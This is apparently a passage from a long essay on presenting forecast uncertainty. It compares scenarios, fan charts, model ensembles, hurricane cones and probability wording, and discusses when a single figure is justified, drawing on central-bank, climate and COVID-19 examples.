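| | Q3 2026 | Q3 2027 | Q3 2028 | Q3 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder scenario | 2.7% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Central projection | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
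| Adverse scenario | 3.1% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The new names are more informative than letters because readers can see from them which path is the baseline. The figures also show whether higher or lower inflation is the greater risk. In the third quarter of 2027, inflation in the adverse scenario is 1.5 points above the central projection, while in the milder scenario it is only 0.2 points below. This agrees with the committee's judgement that strong inflationary pressure was a greater risk than weak pressure.

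The Bank was also still publishing fan charts more than two years after it promised to act on Bernanke's recommendations. Staff now calculated their width only from forecast errors since 2004 and did not try to represent the current skew. This answered the complaint about ad hoc adjustments, but readers who looked only at the fan, and not at the scenarios in the same report, would not learn that the committee was more worried about high inflation than low inflation.

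Scenarios also showed how policy might respond, as Lombardelli had said they could. All three inflation paths assume the same market interest rates, so the Bank of England used separate simulations to work out what some simple policy rules would recommend in each case. The rules gave higher interest rates than the market expected in the adverse scenario. In the other two, they gave similar rates for about a year and lower ones after that. A fan chart of inflation can't show this, because the right response to 4% inflation depends on what caused it.

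The Bank may have returned to a central projection in July because a baseline had become easier to agree on, so the return doesn't prove that the April experiment failed. Oil futures had averaged about $100 a barrel before the April report and $78 before the July one. The return also doesn't show which format readers understood better, because readers had different information in the two months.

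### What have experiments tested?

Experiments allow a fairer comparison, but the main ones compare single-figure forecasts with bands and leave out scenarios. In Rholes and Petersen's laboratory economy, groups of participants predicted inflation, and their combined expectations affected later inflation. The automated central bank gave some groups no projection, some a single line, and others a line with a band. The single line kept expectations closer to the central bank's projection.

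*Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), examined whether this advantage lasts after a forecast turns out wrong. The researchers first showed several chart formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. About 80% of the public could find the most likely value whatever the format. Half of those who saw a single line with no band thought it showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. Fan charts did best overall at conveying both the forecast and its uncertainty, although people found a single line easier to read.

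The researchers then ran a longer experiment in which participants predicted inflation in an invented economy. Participants saw the central bank's forecast as a line or a fan, learned that the first year's forecast had missed, and finally saw an updated forecast. They could revise their predictions after each step. Before they saw any forecast, 65% of predictions for the last year were within half a point of the best possible forecast. That share rose to 90% after they saw the central bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after they learned of the miss, and recovered to 84% after the update.

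The table shows how much further people's predictions were, on average, from the central bank's forecast when they were shown a fan instead of a line. A negative number means the fan kept them closer. McMahon and colleagues call a miss "unlucky" if it moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for the last year.

| Stage of the experiment | Fan compared with line (percentage points) |
|---|---|
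| After seeing the forecast | +0.03 |
| After any miss | −0.01, not significant |
| After an unlucky miss | −0.05 |
| After a large unlucky miss | −0.12 |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | −0.25 |
| After the updated forecast | +0.01, not significant |

McMahon and colleagues describe the fan as an insurance policy, the same comparison that Stedtnitz and colleagues made in their study of vaccines. The comparison fits because the fan did slight harm at the start and helped only after bad surprises. Averaged over all the misses, the benefit was close to zero, and it didn't last. After the updated forecast, the fan made no significant difference even among people who had seen an unlucky miss.

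The sample may also be smaller than the 1,600 participants the researchers report. Each person completed two rounds, and the main results rest on 1,598 observations, which suggests about 800 people.

The 70% and 90% bands did not differ significantly in how well they helped participants cope with a miss. But the wider band did more to correct overconfidence. When asked for limits that would almost certainly contain the true value, most people gave a range narrower than the one that had held the middle half of past inflation rates. The 90% band widened their ranges by about 0.12 points on average, which left them still far too narrow.

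These results weaken Bernanke's argument for removing the fan, at least if the alternative is a single line. McMahon and colleagues did not compare a fan with three scenarios, so the results don't show that the fan is better. To test this fairly, researchers could give some people a fan and others a set of scenarios based on the same distribution, then ask both groups how likely high inflation was, and ask again after the forecast had missed.

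### When the worst case becomes the default

Readers sometimes favour an extreme scenario over the middle one. In climate research, the most extreme scenario became a default. RCP8.5 is a path of very high greenhouse gas emissions, named after the extra heating it would cause by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Many studies and news articles presented results from RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, as what would happen under "business as usual". People also took the reasonable worst case for COVID-19 to be a forecast.

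In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed removing most references to the two scenarios from the Fifth National Climate Assessment, which much of the US government's climate planning relies on. The administration argued that the scenarios are not expected paths for emissions and are not relevant to policy (Dessler 2026, *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*). Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist, opposed the change in a public comment.

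On the first ground, he replied that the assessment had never called the scenarios expected. He found 98 passages that mention either scenario. Of these, 84 describe it as very high, six describe it as high, and eight give no description. None calls it business as usual. This is a good defence of the assessment, but readers can still mistake a correctly labelled worst case for a forecast.

On the second ground, Dessler argued that planners care about temperatures more than emissions. Even if emissions never follow RCP8.5, the climate may warm more in response to emissions than most models suggest. He ran a simple climate model with 841 sets of parameters, all consistent with the warming observed so far. With moderate emissions, 0.5% of the runs ended the century hotter than the middle run with very high emissions, which warmed by about 4°C. That much warming is therefore possible without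 implausible emissions, and Dessler thinks risk planners would be wrong to assume it won't happen.

The calculation also shows that this outcome is unlikely, since half a percent of 841 runs is about four runs. It gives even less support to the hotter half of the very high scenario's range, which lies above 4°C. The more direct way to describe this risk would be to assume moderate emissions and report the upper end of the band around them. Dessler accepts that this is possible but notes that few studies have done it, while many have examined RCP8.5.

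Deleting the scenario would prevent people from mistaking it for a forecast, but a city planning sea defences would lose most of the available research on severe warming. Stating the likelihood of the assumed warming beside each result would address the same confusion without losing the research. The assessment already does part of this where it describes the effects of a given amount of warming without specifying the emissions that would cause it, but it doesn't say how likely that warming is.

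### Can scenarios have weights?

Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, propose a way to connect scenarios to probabilities. The Federal Reserve published the paper in its staff series, but only one of the four authors works there, and the paper does not represent the Fed's position. They start from a reference distribution, which is the best available estimate of how likely each outcome is, whatever its cause. This reference could come from a statistical model, a survey or a committee's judgement. Each scenario also needs its own distribution, not just a line. They then find the mixture of scenarios closest to the reference.

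Here is an invented example for inflation in a year's time.

| | Below 2% | 2% to 4% | Above 4% | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild scenario | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Central scenario | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Severe scenario | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Weighted mixture | 26% | 40% | 34% | |

If the reference distribution is 26%, 40% and 34%, these weights reproduce it. For inflation above 4%, the sum is 0.2 × 0% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 34%. A reader who took the central scenario as the forecast would put that chance at only 20%. The staff can also use this method to check whether a scenario is missing. Without the severe scenario, no mixture of the other two could put the chance of inflation above 4% higher than 20%, so the staff would know they needed a worse case.

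Adrian and colleagues applied this to the Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, shortly before the financial crisis turned into a deep recession. The worst was a "credit crunch" in which the economy shrank by 0.4%. They used two reference distributions from the time, one from staff at the New York Fed, who saw a 25% chance that the economy would shrink, and one from a survey of professional forecasters, who saw a 7% chance. The credit crunch received a weight of 24% with the first and about 1% with the second. Even with the more pessimistic reference, the mixture did not include enough severe outcomes, so the method would have shown that none of the scenarios was bad enough.

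The 24% is partly due to the method's rule that no scenario may receive more weight than the baseline. The baseline, the credit crunch and two optimistic scenarios all received the same weight, so without that rule the credit crunch might have received more.

Weights can differ widely between references in calm periods too. For December 2018, the baseline had a weight of 48% and a financial recession 7% under one reference, compared with 87% and 0.3% under another. Adrian and colleagues recommend reporting the weights for every plausible reference and treating the differences as a measure of uncertainty. This shows the uncertainty openly, but it gives officials who wanted a simple story another range to interpret.

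The weights are also easy to mistake for probabilities. They are probabilities only if all the distributions come from the same model and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. Otherwise, a weight of 0.3 on a severe scenario means that its outcomes help to match the reference, not that the events in the story have a 30% chance of happening, because high inflation could have some other cause.

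Bank of England staff later applied a version of the method to the April 2026 scenarios, using British firms' inflation expectations as the reference (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026, *Making scenarios add up*). Scenario B received nearly two thirds of the weight, C one third and A almost none. Leaving out C reduced the share of risks the scenarios covered from 99% to between 87% and 89%, which is a good reason to have published it. But staff had placed Scenario C's energy prices near the top 5% of what the options market implied, so if that market was right, a newspaper that reported a one in three chance of Scenario C would have been badly wrong.

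## Which displays help people use a wide range?

When scenarios come without probabilities, readers have to guess how likely each one is. Other remedies change how modellers present the full set of model runs, which contains the model's own probabilities. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) reports that 48 of the 57 forecast charts in its sample showed uncertainty, a much higher share than Hullman found among charts in general. Of those 48, 29 used a band, 14 compared several models or scenarios, and five described the uncertainty in words.

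### Individual runs

Runs that peak in different weeks can all rise far above the top of a band, which many readers assume is about as high as any peak will go. Drawing the individual runs corrects this. In *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021) give an example from their work on intensive care in Europe during the COVID-19 pandemic. They simulated two strategies 100 times each: a "scheduled" strategy, in which the government imposes restrictions on fixed dates, and a "reactive" strategy, in which it imposes them when the number of intensive care patients reaches a threshold.

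The median curves for the two strategies look very similar, as do the median height and date of the peak, but the individual runs look different. The height of the first peak is more uncertain than its date under the scheduled strategy, and both vary a great deal under the reactive strategy. Officials who choose the scheduled strategy therefore mainly need to know how many extra beds to find, while those who choose the reactive one may also need to know how quickly they can get them.

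McCabe and colleagues coloured each run's curve by the height of its first peak. They added a second chart beside the curves that showed the height and date of each run's first peak as a dot in the same colour, so that readers could match the two. They did not report testing the design on readers. The best evidence that officials like such charts is that modellers in New Zealand and Australia told Hadley and colleagues they had shown trajectories to policymakers.

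When a chart shows individual runs, its highest line depends on how many runs the modeller draws, a weakness that bands don't have. If peak demand follows a bell curve around 1,000 beds with a standard deviation of 300, the highest of 10 runs will average about 1,460 beds, the highest of 100 about 1,750, and the highest of 1,000 about 1,970. A newspaper that always quotes the highest line would therefore report a worse epidemic if the modellers drew more runs.

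Drawing only a few runs can leave out the worst outcomes. A random sample of 10 has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5%. McCabe and colleagues mention a team that ranked its runs by total cases and drew representative curves from each tenth, which leaves less to chance.

### The chance of crossing a limit

Officials often need to know whether demand will exceed a particular limit, which a band shows only indirectly. Modellers can instead report the share of runs that exceed the limit. McCabe and colleagues did this for an assumed capacity of 1,500 intensive care beds. Demand exceeded capacity in 50% of the runs under the scheduled strategy and 70% under the reactive one, a difference that the medians could not show.

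That result alone isn't enough to choose a strategy, because the model also projected that shortages would be shorter under the reactive strategy. The percentages are also imprecise. If the two sets of 100 runs were independent, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. More runs would reduce this error, but not the error from a wrong assumption.

Threshold probabilities can be very sensitive to such assumptions. If a hospital has 1,300 beds and a projected demand of 1,000, again with a standard deviation of 300, the chance of a shortage is about 16%. If the central estimate should have been 1,100, the chance is about 25%. An error of about 10% in the projection has raised the probability by more than half, and an official who sees only "16%" cannot tell how sensitive it is. A modeller can show this by giving the probability under several assumptions, but the official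 then has a range to interpret again.

The Australian state of Victoria used results of this kind throughout 2020 and 2021. *COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria, Australia 2020–2021* (Scott, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2023) describes how modellers simulated outbreaks that began with a single infection and counted how often they reached an average of more than 30 diagnoses a day within 90 days. If the first person infected was also the first case detected, light restrictions contained the outbreak 94% of the time. Containment was much harder if the virus had spread before anyone noticed it.

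The government could act on this because it showed that an unexplained case called for a stronger response than a case detected in a traveller on arrival. The account comes from the modellers and health officials involved, who did not test whether ministers understood the percentages better than they would have understood a band.

### Adding size and duration

A shortage of one bed for one day counts as much towards a threshold probability as a shortage of 1,000 beds for a month. Wiggins, Varughese and colleagues (2025), in *The decision uncertainty toolkit*, propose a measure that also reflects how large a shortage is and how long it lasts:

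expected risk = (1/N) × the sum, over all runs and days, of max(demand − capacity, 0)

Here N is the number of runs. For each day of each run, the modeller counts the patients above capacity, recording zero if there is room for everyone. The modeller then adds up these counts and divides by N to get the average number of bed-days per run by which demand exceeds capacity.

Wiggins and colleagues illustrate the measure with invented results for a hospital system with 750 beds, based on 1,727 runs over 200 days.

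| | Policy A: close schools | Policy B: mandatory masks |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak demand (beds) | 767 | 781 |
| Share of runs that exceed capacity | 49% | 53% |
| Expected risk (bed-days) | 3,862 | 3,267 |
| Change in expected risk compared with doing nothing | −91.5% | −92.8% |

Policy A looks slightly better on the first two measures, but B has a lower expected risk because demand falls faster after the peak. An official who saw only the average peaks would probably have chosen A.

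The same example shows how averages can mislead. Among the conventional measures for Policy A, Wiggins and colleagues list an average shortage at the peak of 17 beds, which is the average peak of 767 minus the capacity of 750. But spare beds in a mild epidemic can't make up for a shortage in a severe one. If one run peaked at 400 and another at 1,134, the average peak would be 767, but the shortages would be 0 and 384, an average of 192. The expected-risk formula avoids this error by subtracting capacity before averaging.

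The new measure also has drawbacks. A policy that leaves a hospital 10 beds short for 30 days in every run scores 300, and so does one that causes no shortage in nine runs out of ten but a shortage of 3,000 bed-days in the tenth. Many officials would strongly prefer the first, and Wiggins and colleagues advise against using the score alone. They also describe the last row of the table as a reduction in the risk of exceeding capacity, so a minister could easily take "92.8%" to mean that a shortage had become very unlikely, although one occurs in 53% of the runs.

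The toolkit was developed with feedback from conferences and from two workshops in early 2024, one with nine modellers and one with seven decision-makers. The decision-makers were interested in the fan charts and the standard written explanations, while the modellers wanted to extract extra figures, such as the chance of crossing different limits. Seven people are too few to show what officials in general want, but their interest in fan charts is a reason for designers not to assume that officials will welcome a new measure of risk.

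### Comparing options run by run

When the ranges for two policies overlap, readers may conclude that the projections don't show which is better, even when one policy does better in every run of the model. In an invented example, option A leads to between 2,000 and 20,000 deaths, depending on how contagious and deadly the virus is. Option B leads to 20% fewer deaths in every run, so its range is 1,600 to 16,000. The table shows five of the runs.

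| Run | Deaths under A | Deaths under B | Lives saved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 2,800 | 700 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 11,000 | 8,800 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |

The ranges overlap almost entirely, but B is better in every row. The uncertainty about the virus affects both options equally, so it makes little difference to the choice between them. Pairing each figure for A with each figure for B gives 25 comparisons, and B has more deaths in 10 of them. A reader who sees two separate bands is in effect making all 25, but only five of them, one per row, compare A and B for the same virus.

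To make this comparison, modellers have to run both options with the same parameters and, where possible, the same random events. They can then report the range of the difference, here 400 to 4,000 lives saved, and the share of runs in which B is better. The table of British deaths in *Report 9* allowed such a comparison. Projected deaths without controls varied by 140,000 depending on the initial reproduction number, but the strictest measures gave the fewest deaths in every row.

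The Victorian modellers came close to this method in September 2020, when the state was deciding whether to ease restrictions on 14 or 28 September. They selected 1,000 simulated epidemics that matched the recorded cases and applied both dates to each. The number of infections varied widely between simulations, but waiting two more weeks could more than halve the risk of a resurgence. The government, which also considered other evidence, began easing on 28 September. Scott and colleagues conclude that the better policy can be fairly clear even when the course of the epidemic is highly uncertain, and note that this is difficult to communicate.

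One limit of run-by-run comparison is that runs may agree only because they share an assumption. Option B is better in every run of the example because the modeller fixed the 20% reduction in advance. If the real effect could be anything from a 40% reduction to a 5% increase, the modeller has to vary it between runs, and B will no longer be better in every run.

The width of the range still matters if B has costs. Suppose a government thinks B is worthwhile only if it saves at least 1,000 lives, and B does so in runs 3, 4 and 5 but not in runs 1 and 2. The government then needs to know how likely a severe epidemic is, a question that comparing the runs had seemed to avoid. Comparing the runs works best when the options cost about the same or when one is better by a wide margin.

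### Several models on one chart

A band can hide disagreement between models. If half the models project 2°C of warming and half project 4°C, a band with a central line at 3°C highlights an outcome that none of them projects. One remedy is to draw a line for each model.

*Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four displays of projections from 22 climate models with 480 people. The displays showed a 95% band, a 95% band with a 50% band inside it, all 22 lines, or nine representative lines. The researchers also rearranged the data so that the models were spread evenly, followed a bell curve or formed two clusters. People who saw lines were better at identifying the pattern, while people who saw bands were more likely to assume a bell curve. The bands also made the range of plausible outcomes seem narrower.

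A second experiment, with 900 people, tested whether designers could use thicker or darker lines to mark some of the nine models as more important. People could still recognise the overall pattern, but very faint lines made the range seem narrower. A designer who fades a less credible model may therefore lead readers to ignore it altogether.

#### Trust and accuracy

People trust a band more than a collection of lines, even when the band is less useful to them. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, showed 200 Americans real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in November 2021. Each person rated 16 charts for trustworthiness from 0 to 100. The 95% band scored highest. A single median line scored about 10 points lower than the band, two forecasts 36 points lower and nine forecasts 19 points lower. Showing more than nine forecasts made no difference.

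Some of that gap arose because the separate forecasts covered a wider range than the band. When the researchers matched the ranges in a second experiment, nine forecasts scored only about 14 points below the band. People could count up to about eight or ten lines accurately, which is another reason not to draw many more.

Participants also said whether they expected deaths to rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks. Recorded deaths fell by 32%, and most charts with several forecasts led more people to expect a fall than the band or the single line did. In the second experiment, only 5 of 99 people were unsure of the trend after seeing the band, compared with 49 after seeing two forecasts, so the band seems to have made people more confident but not more accurate.

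This is weaker evidence against bands than it looks. The researchers tested a single two-week period and scored answers by what happened rather than by what the charts showed. If the median line was roughly flat, someone who read it correctly would have been marked wrong. The period also ended in the week of Thanksgiving, when some deaths may not have been reported until later.

In a third experiment, 800 people saw the same band with different labels. People told it was a 95% interval gave it an average trust rating of 70, and people told it was a 25% interval gave it 51. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the 25% label implies a standard deviation about six times as large as the 95% label does. The label made some difference to trust, but probably less than it should have, which looks like variance neglect.

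#### Perceived risk

Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, concluded that charts showing forecasts from six or more models increased people's sense of risk more than the other charts they tested. In one experiment, 1,200 Californians rated the risk to themselves and others on a seven-point scale before and after seeing a chart of deaths in their state. The chart with six models raised the average rating by 0.13 points and the chart with a 95% band raised it by 0.09, while the chart with a 50% band lowered it by 0.03.

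These effects are tiny, and a chart of past deaths with no forecast at all also raised the rating by 0.13. What the vertical axis measured mattered more. Charts of cumulative deaths, which can never fall, increased people's sense of risk, while charts of weekly deaths hardly changed it. Health departments should probably consider what the axis measures before they consider how to draw uncertainty.

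The display may have more effect on the advice people give to others. *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff, 2025) reports an April 2021 study in which 309 Americans advised hypothetical friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child back to school. The friends had set a limit of 300 new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people. The study used ten forecasts of cases that teams had submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some participants saw the ten forecasts separately, some saw a summary based on their medians, and some saw both.

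| Chart | Average width of the range people gave | Thought cases would probably exceed 300 | Advised sending the child to school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate forecasts | 414 | 79% | 37.5% |
| Summary only | 256 | 67% | 49.0% |
| Both together | 305 | 64% | 55.4% |

Two of the ten forecasts were unusually high, and Yang and colleagues think these outliers made people who saw only the separate forecasts more cautious. But people who saw both the separate forecasts and the summary chart were the least cautious, even though they saw the same outliers. The summary may have reassured them by showing that most forecasts were lower.

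The last two percentages in each row of the table add up to more than 116%, so at least 16% of each group must have expected cases to exceed the friends' limit and still advised sending the child to school. None of the charts prevented this. Some of these people may have disagreed with the limit, but others may not have connected it with the forecast. Officials may also need help connecting a forecast with a limit, which is a reason to report the chance of crossing the limit directly.

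Yang and colleagues then showed the first two groups the chart they had not yet seen. The average range narrowed to 296 among those who had started with separate forecasts and widened to 403 among those who had started with the summary, so each group ended roughly where the other had begun. Both groups' advice hardly changed. The researchers recommend showing both charts from the start, which is sensible because many website visitors will never click through to the second one.

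A follow-up with 316 people, about flu vaccination, tested the order of the forecasts. People gave wider ranges when the forecasts were arranged from narrowest to widest (839 on average) than when the order was random (657). But more than 90% of every group recommended the vaccine, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect on decisions.

#### Averaging or picking one

Showing several models also gives readers more chances to cherry-pick. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, but others chose the one they thought most likely and ignored the rest. Some relied on accidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed.

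The arrangement of the forecasts affects how much weight people give to the worst one. In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025), people gave more weight to the worst case than to the best when the forecasts were evenly spread. When most forecasts clustered near one end, people sometimes discounted the one that stood apart. Two high forecasts, as in Yang and colleagues' study, may be harder to dismiss than one. A modelling team may therefore struggle to get attention for an alarming but well-founded projection if no other team has a similar one.

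None of these studies measured whether people picked the forecast that suited their politics. The participants were members of the public, so the results are weak evidence of how a minister who can choose between competing teams would act. In the closest test with officials, Bosetti and colleagues' experiment in Paris, showing a dot for every model helped on some measures but not others.

### The hurricane cone

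A familiar display can mislead people for years. The US National Hurricane Center's maps show a cone that starts at a storm's current position and widens over the next five days. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues describe it as a 66% interval for the storm's path. The cone widens because the forecast becomes less certain, but many people think the storm is getting bigger and stronger. Some still make this mistake after someone has explained the cone to them.

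The edge of the cone causes another problem. Yang and colleagues cite research in which residents were more willing to evacuate if they lived inside the cone. But houses just inside and just outside the line face almost the same danger, and with a 66% interval the storm's centre will go outside the cone about one time in three. Wind and flooding can also reach places far from the centre. A colour that fades towards the edge would make the line less abrupt, though it wouldn't show how far the damage might extend.

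In 2024 the National Hurricane Center introduced an experimental version of its forecast cone map that also shows hurricane and tropical storm warnings inland. The warnings show people outside the cone more directly that they are in danger. The map keeps the cone's widening shape, which makes the storm appear to grow.

Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues report that drawing a set of possible tracks removes the impression that the storm is growing. But it may also make the storm seem less dangerous. In studies that Yang and colleagues summarise, people who saw separate tracks expected less damage and perceived less uncertainty than people who saw a cone. In another study, people were less likely to evacuate after seeing moving displays of separate tracks. Flood experts who saw separate forecasts were more inclined to wait before ordering an evacuation.

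These results are the opposite of those from the school experiment, in which separate forecasts made people more cautious. What the lines represent may explain the difference. Everyone in a county has reason to worry about two high lines on a chart of its cases, but someone 50 kilometres from a storm track may feel safe if they don't realise that it shows only the storm's centre. Designers therefore can't assume that a format that works for an epidemic will work for a storm.

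### Wording the range

Most people encounter ranges in sentences rather than charts. Hart and colleagues' guidance for the European Food Safety Authority supports the authority's advice against giving a range without a probability, because such a range has no defined meaning. One of its example statements gives a 90% probability that between 10 and 100 infected organisms will enter the EU in a year, and a 5% probability that more than 100 will. Readers can work out that the remaining 5% is the probability that fewer than 10 will enter.

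Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory's studies support adding a probability and a best estimate to a range, and Savelli and Joslyn's work supports putting the probability in the same sentence as the range. A hospital could therefore replace "400 to 1,600 beds" with "about 1,000 beds, with a 95% chance of needing between 400 and 1,600 if the restrictions stay in place". The longer version is still short enough for a news article.

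Under the guidance, communicators should also state any conditions and express the same degree of certainty in headlines as in the assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's summary broke the second rule by using the word "established". But Hart and colleagues make an exception where the law or decision-makers require a plain verdict, such as "safe" or "not safe", and the uncertainty then stays out of the main message. They acknowledge that parts of the guidance rest on judgement because the research doesn't cover every question.

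Words such as "likely" are more difficult, because people understand them differently. The authority recommends using them only with a numerical definition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has fixed definitions for its terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
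| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These definitions help only readers who know them. When the IPCC gives a "likely" range for warming, the true value may have up to a one-in-three chance of lying outside it, about the same as the chance that a hurricane leaves its cone. Readers can't know this from an article that drops the definition and says only that warming "will likely be" within the range. Printing the percentage beside the word each time would be easy, and it would also help translators, who may not have an exact equivalent for "likely".

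### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how well researchers have tested them on readers, with the best tested first. "Designers' judgement" means that support for the remedy comes mainly from mathematics or from the experience of the people who made the display.

| Remedy | Misreading it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give a central estimate and a probability with the range | Treating all values as equally likely, or focusing on one end | Several experiments with the public, mostly favourable |
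| Show several models, preferably with a summary | Assuming a bell curve, or overlooking disagreement | Several large experiments with the public, with mixed effects on trust and decisions |
| Replace the hurricane cone with separate tracks | Thinking that the storm is growing | Experiments show that it corrects the error but may reduce the sense of danger |
| Draw individual epidemic runs | Taking the edge of the band as the highest possible peak | Designers' judgement, with some support from modellers who have shown such charts to officials |
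| Report the chance of crossing a limit | Losing sight of the limit that matters for the decision | Designers' judgement, with regular use by one state government |
| Compare options run by run | Taking overlapping ranges to mean that neither option is better | Designers' judgement, with a strong mathematical argument |
| Calculate expected risk | Ignoring how large and how long a shortage would be | Designers' judgement, with feedback from conferences and small workshops |

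These remedies are ordered by how much evidence there is for each, not by how useful they could be. Better wording has the best support, but it mostly corrects small errors in how people picture a range. Comparing options run by run could reverse a decision, and it is near the bottom only because researchers have hardly tested it. A government can ask its modellers for this comparison before those tests are done, because the calculation is correct whether or not the public understands the chart. But it does need to check that its own ministers understand the result, and that the modellers varied the effect of each policy instead of assuming it.

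## Should forecasters ever narrow the range or leave it out?

Better charts don't help a minister who has five minutes and wants one number, so some advisers conclude that forecasters should narrow the range for such people or leave it out. Manski collected versions of this argument in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018). The econometrician Jerry Hausman said at a conference in 1988, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Economists tell a story that President Lyndon Johnson once replied to a forecast, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Colleagues who advised governments repeatedly told Manski that officials would misinterpret a range or stop listening.

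The argument has some force, because many officials did ask for single figures during COVID-19, and a projection can't protect anyone if officials discard it. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, interviewed 21 forecasting experts about the harm that forecasts can do. One said that forecasters also do harm if they build a model too complex for people to use. But another said that "providing just one number is never good enough", and a third warned that people who aren't told about the uncertainty make their own assumptions about it.

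Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions and limited data. He looked for good reasons to make such predictions and found few. He disputes the claim that people can't cope with uncertainty on the grounds that at most 7% of people ever have the anxiety disorder that includes a clinical intolerance of it. This is a weak reply, since policymakers without the disorder can still dislike being given a range. The experiments on trust are better evidence against the claim, because they found that forecasters lose little trust when they give ranges.

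A single figure can also save effort. Suppose an official scores possible results from 0 to 1 and thinks there is a 90% chance that the central projection is right. If it is right, the best plan scores 0.9 and the next best 0.6. The first plan's expected score is then at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and no other plan's can exceed 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. The official can therefore choose the first plan without considering the rest of the range. But if the chance is only 50%, the first plan's minimum expected score falls to 0.45, and another plan's could be as high as 0.80. Few people would be 90% sure of the central projection in the first weeks of an epidemic.

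Manski also accepts single figures in accounts and other rules that everyone has to apply in the same way. The United States needs one population figure for each state to divide seats in the House of Representatives. Hospitals that share a stock of ventilators may need a common planning figure for the same reason. But such figures need not be presented as exact. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a health bill would cut deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It warned that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests that the office could keep the single figure for the accounts and print the 10th and 90th percentiles beside it.

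### When the middle of the range is the wrong number

Planning for the central estimate is a mistake when an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other. Suppose a region's forecast of the hospital beds it will need follows a bell curve centered on 1,000, with a 95% range of 400 to 1,600. Because a shortage harms patients, the government might count each missing bed as four times as bad as each unused one. It should then provide enough beds for an 80% chance of meeting the need, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. That takes about 1,250 beds.

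The table shows how the right number changes with the range and with the relative cost of the two errors.

| A missing bed is | 95% range of 800 to 1,200 | 95% range of 400 to 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as an unused bed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Four times as bad | 1,080 | 1,250 |
| Nine times as bad | 1,130 | 1,380 |

The central estimate is 1,000 in every cell, so an official who received only that figure could not work out any of the other figures. With the wider range and a ratio of four to one, providing 1,000 beds has an expected loss equal to about 600 unused beds, and providing 1,250 reduces it to about 420.

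Even a range without probabilities is more useful than its midpoint. Manski discusses a rule called minimax regret, which is to choose the option that, at worst, falls least short of the best choice. If a missing bed is four times as bad as an unused one and the range is 400 to 1,600, the rule gives 1,360 beds. At worst, 960 beds are unused or 240 are missing, which are equally bad. Providing the midpoint of 1,000 beds could leave the region 600 short, which is two and a half times as bad.

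The ratio of four to one is a judgement about values, and epidemiology can't supply it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) connects this problem to what philosophers call inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Someone has to decide which error would be worse. A modeller who recommends 1,380 beds without explanation has made that decision for the minister. So has a modeller who reports only the central estimate of 1,000, if the minister then plans for it, because that number is right only if an empty bed is as bad as a missing one.

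This suggests a fair way to give a busy minister one number. The minister says how many times worse a shortage would be than a surplus, and the modeller then works out the figure and says how often it would be enough. The minister can act on "1,250 beds, which should be enough in four cases out of five" without studying a chart. The full range should still be available to anyone who disagrees with the ratio.

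Treating one figure as the truth also rules out some sensible plans. Manski points out that someone who acts as if the future were known has no reason to pay for more information or to spread the risk. A government that is certain it will need 1,000 beds won't fund a survey of infections to improve the estimate. It also won't pay for an option on another 400 beds, which it could cancel if the wave turned out to be mild.

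### What modellers think, as well as what their models show

The calculations above assume that the model's probabilities apply to the real world. Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, argues that the Imperial College team behind *Report 9* passed on its results without paying enough attention to how the model differed from the real world. The model contained no care homes or essential workers. The team varied how contagious and how deadly the virus was, but did not discuss how much the differences between the simulated country and Britain might affect the accuracy of the results.

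Nguyen recognises that the wider advice was better than the report on its own. The government website that hosted the report carried a warning not to interpret the results as a forecast. SPI-M-O also considered three papers based on models with different structures, and its consensus statement used words such as "likely" instead of precise figures. But the warning did not indicate how large the errors might be, and the statement did not define its terms or explain how the group had reached its view.

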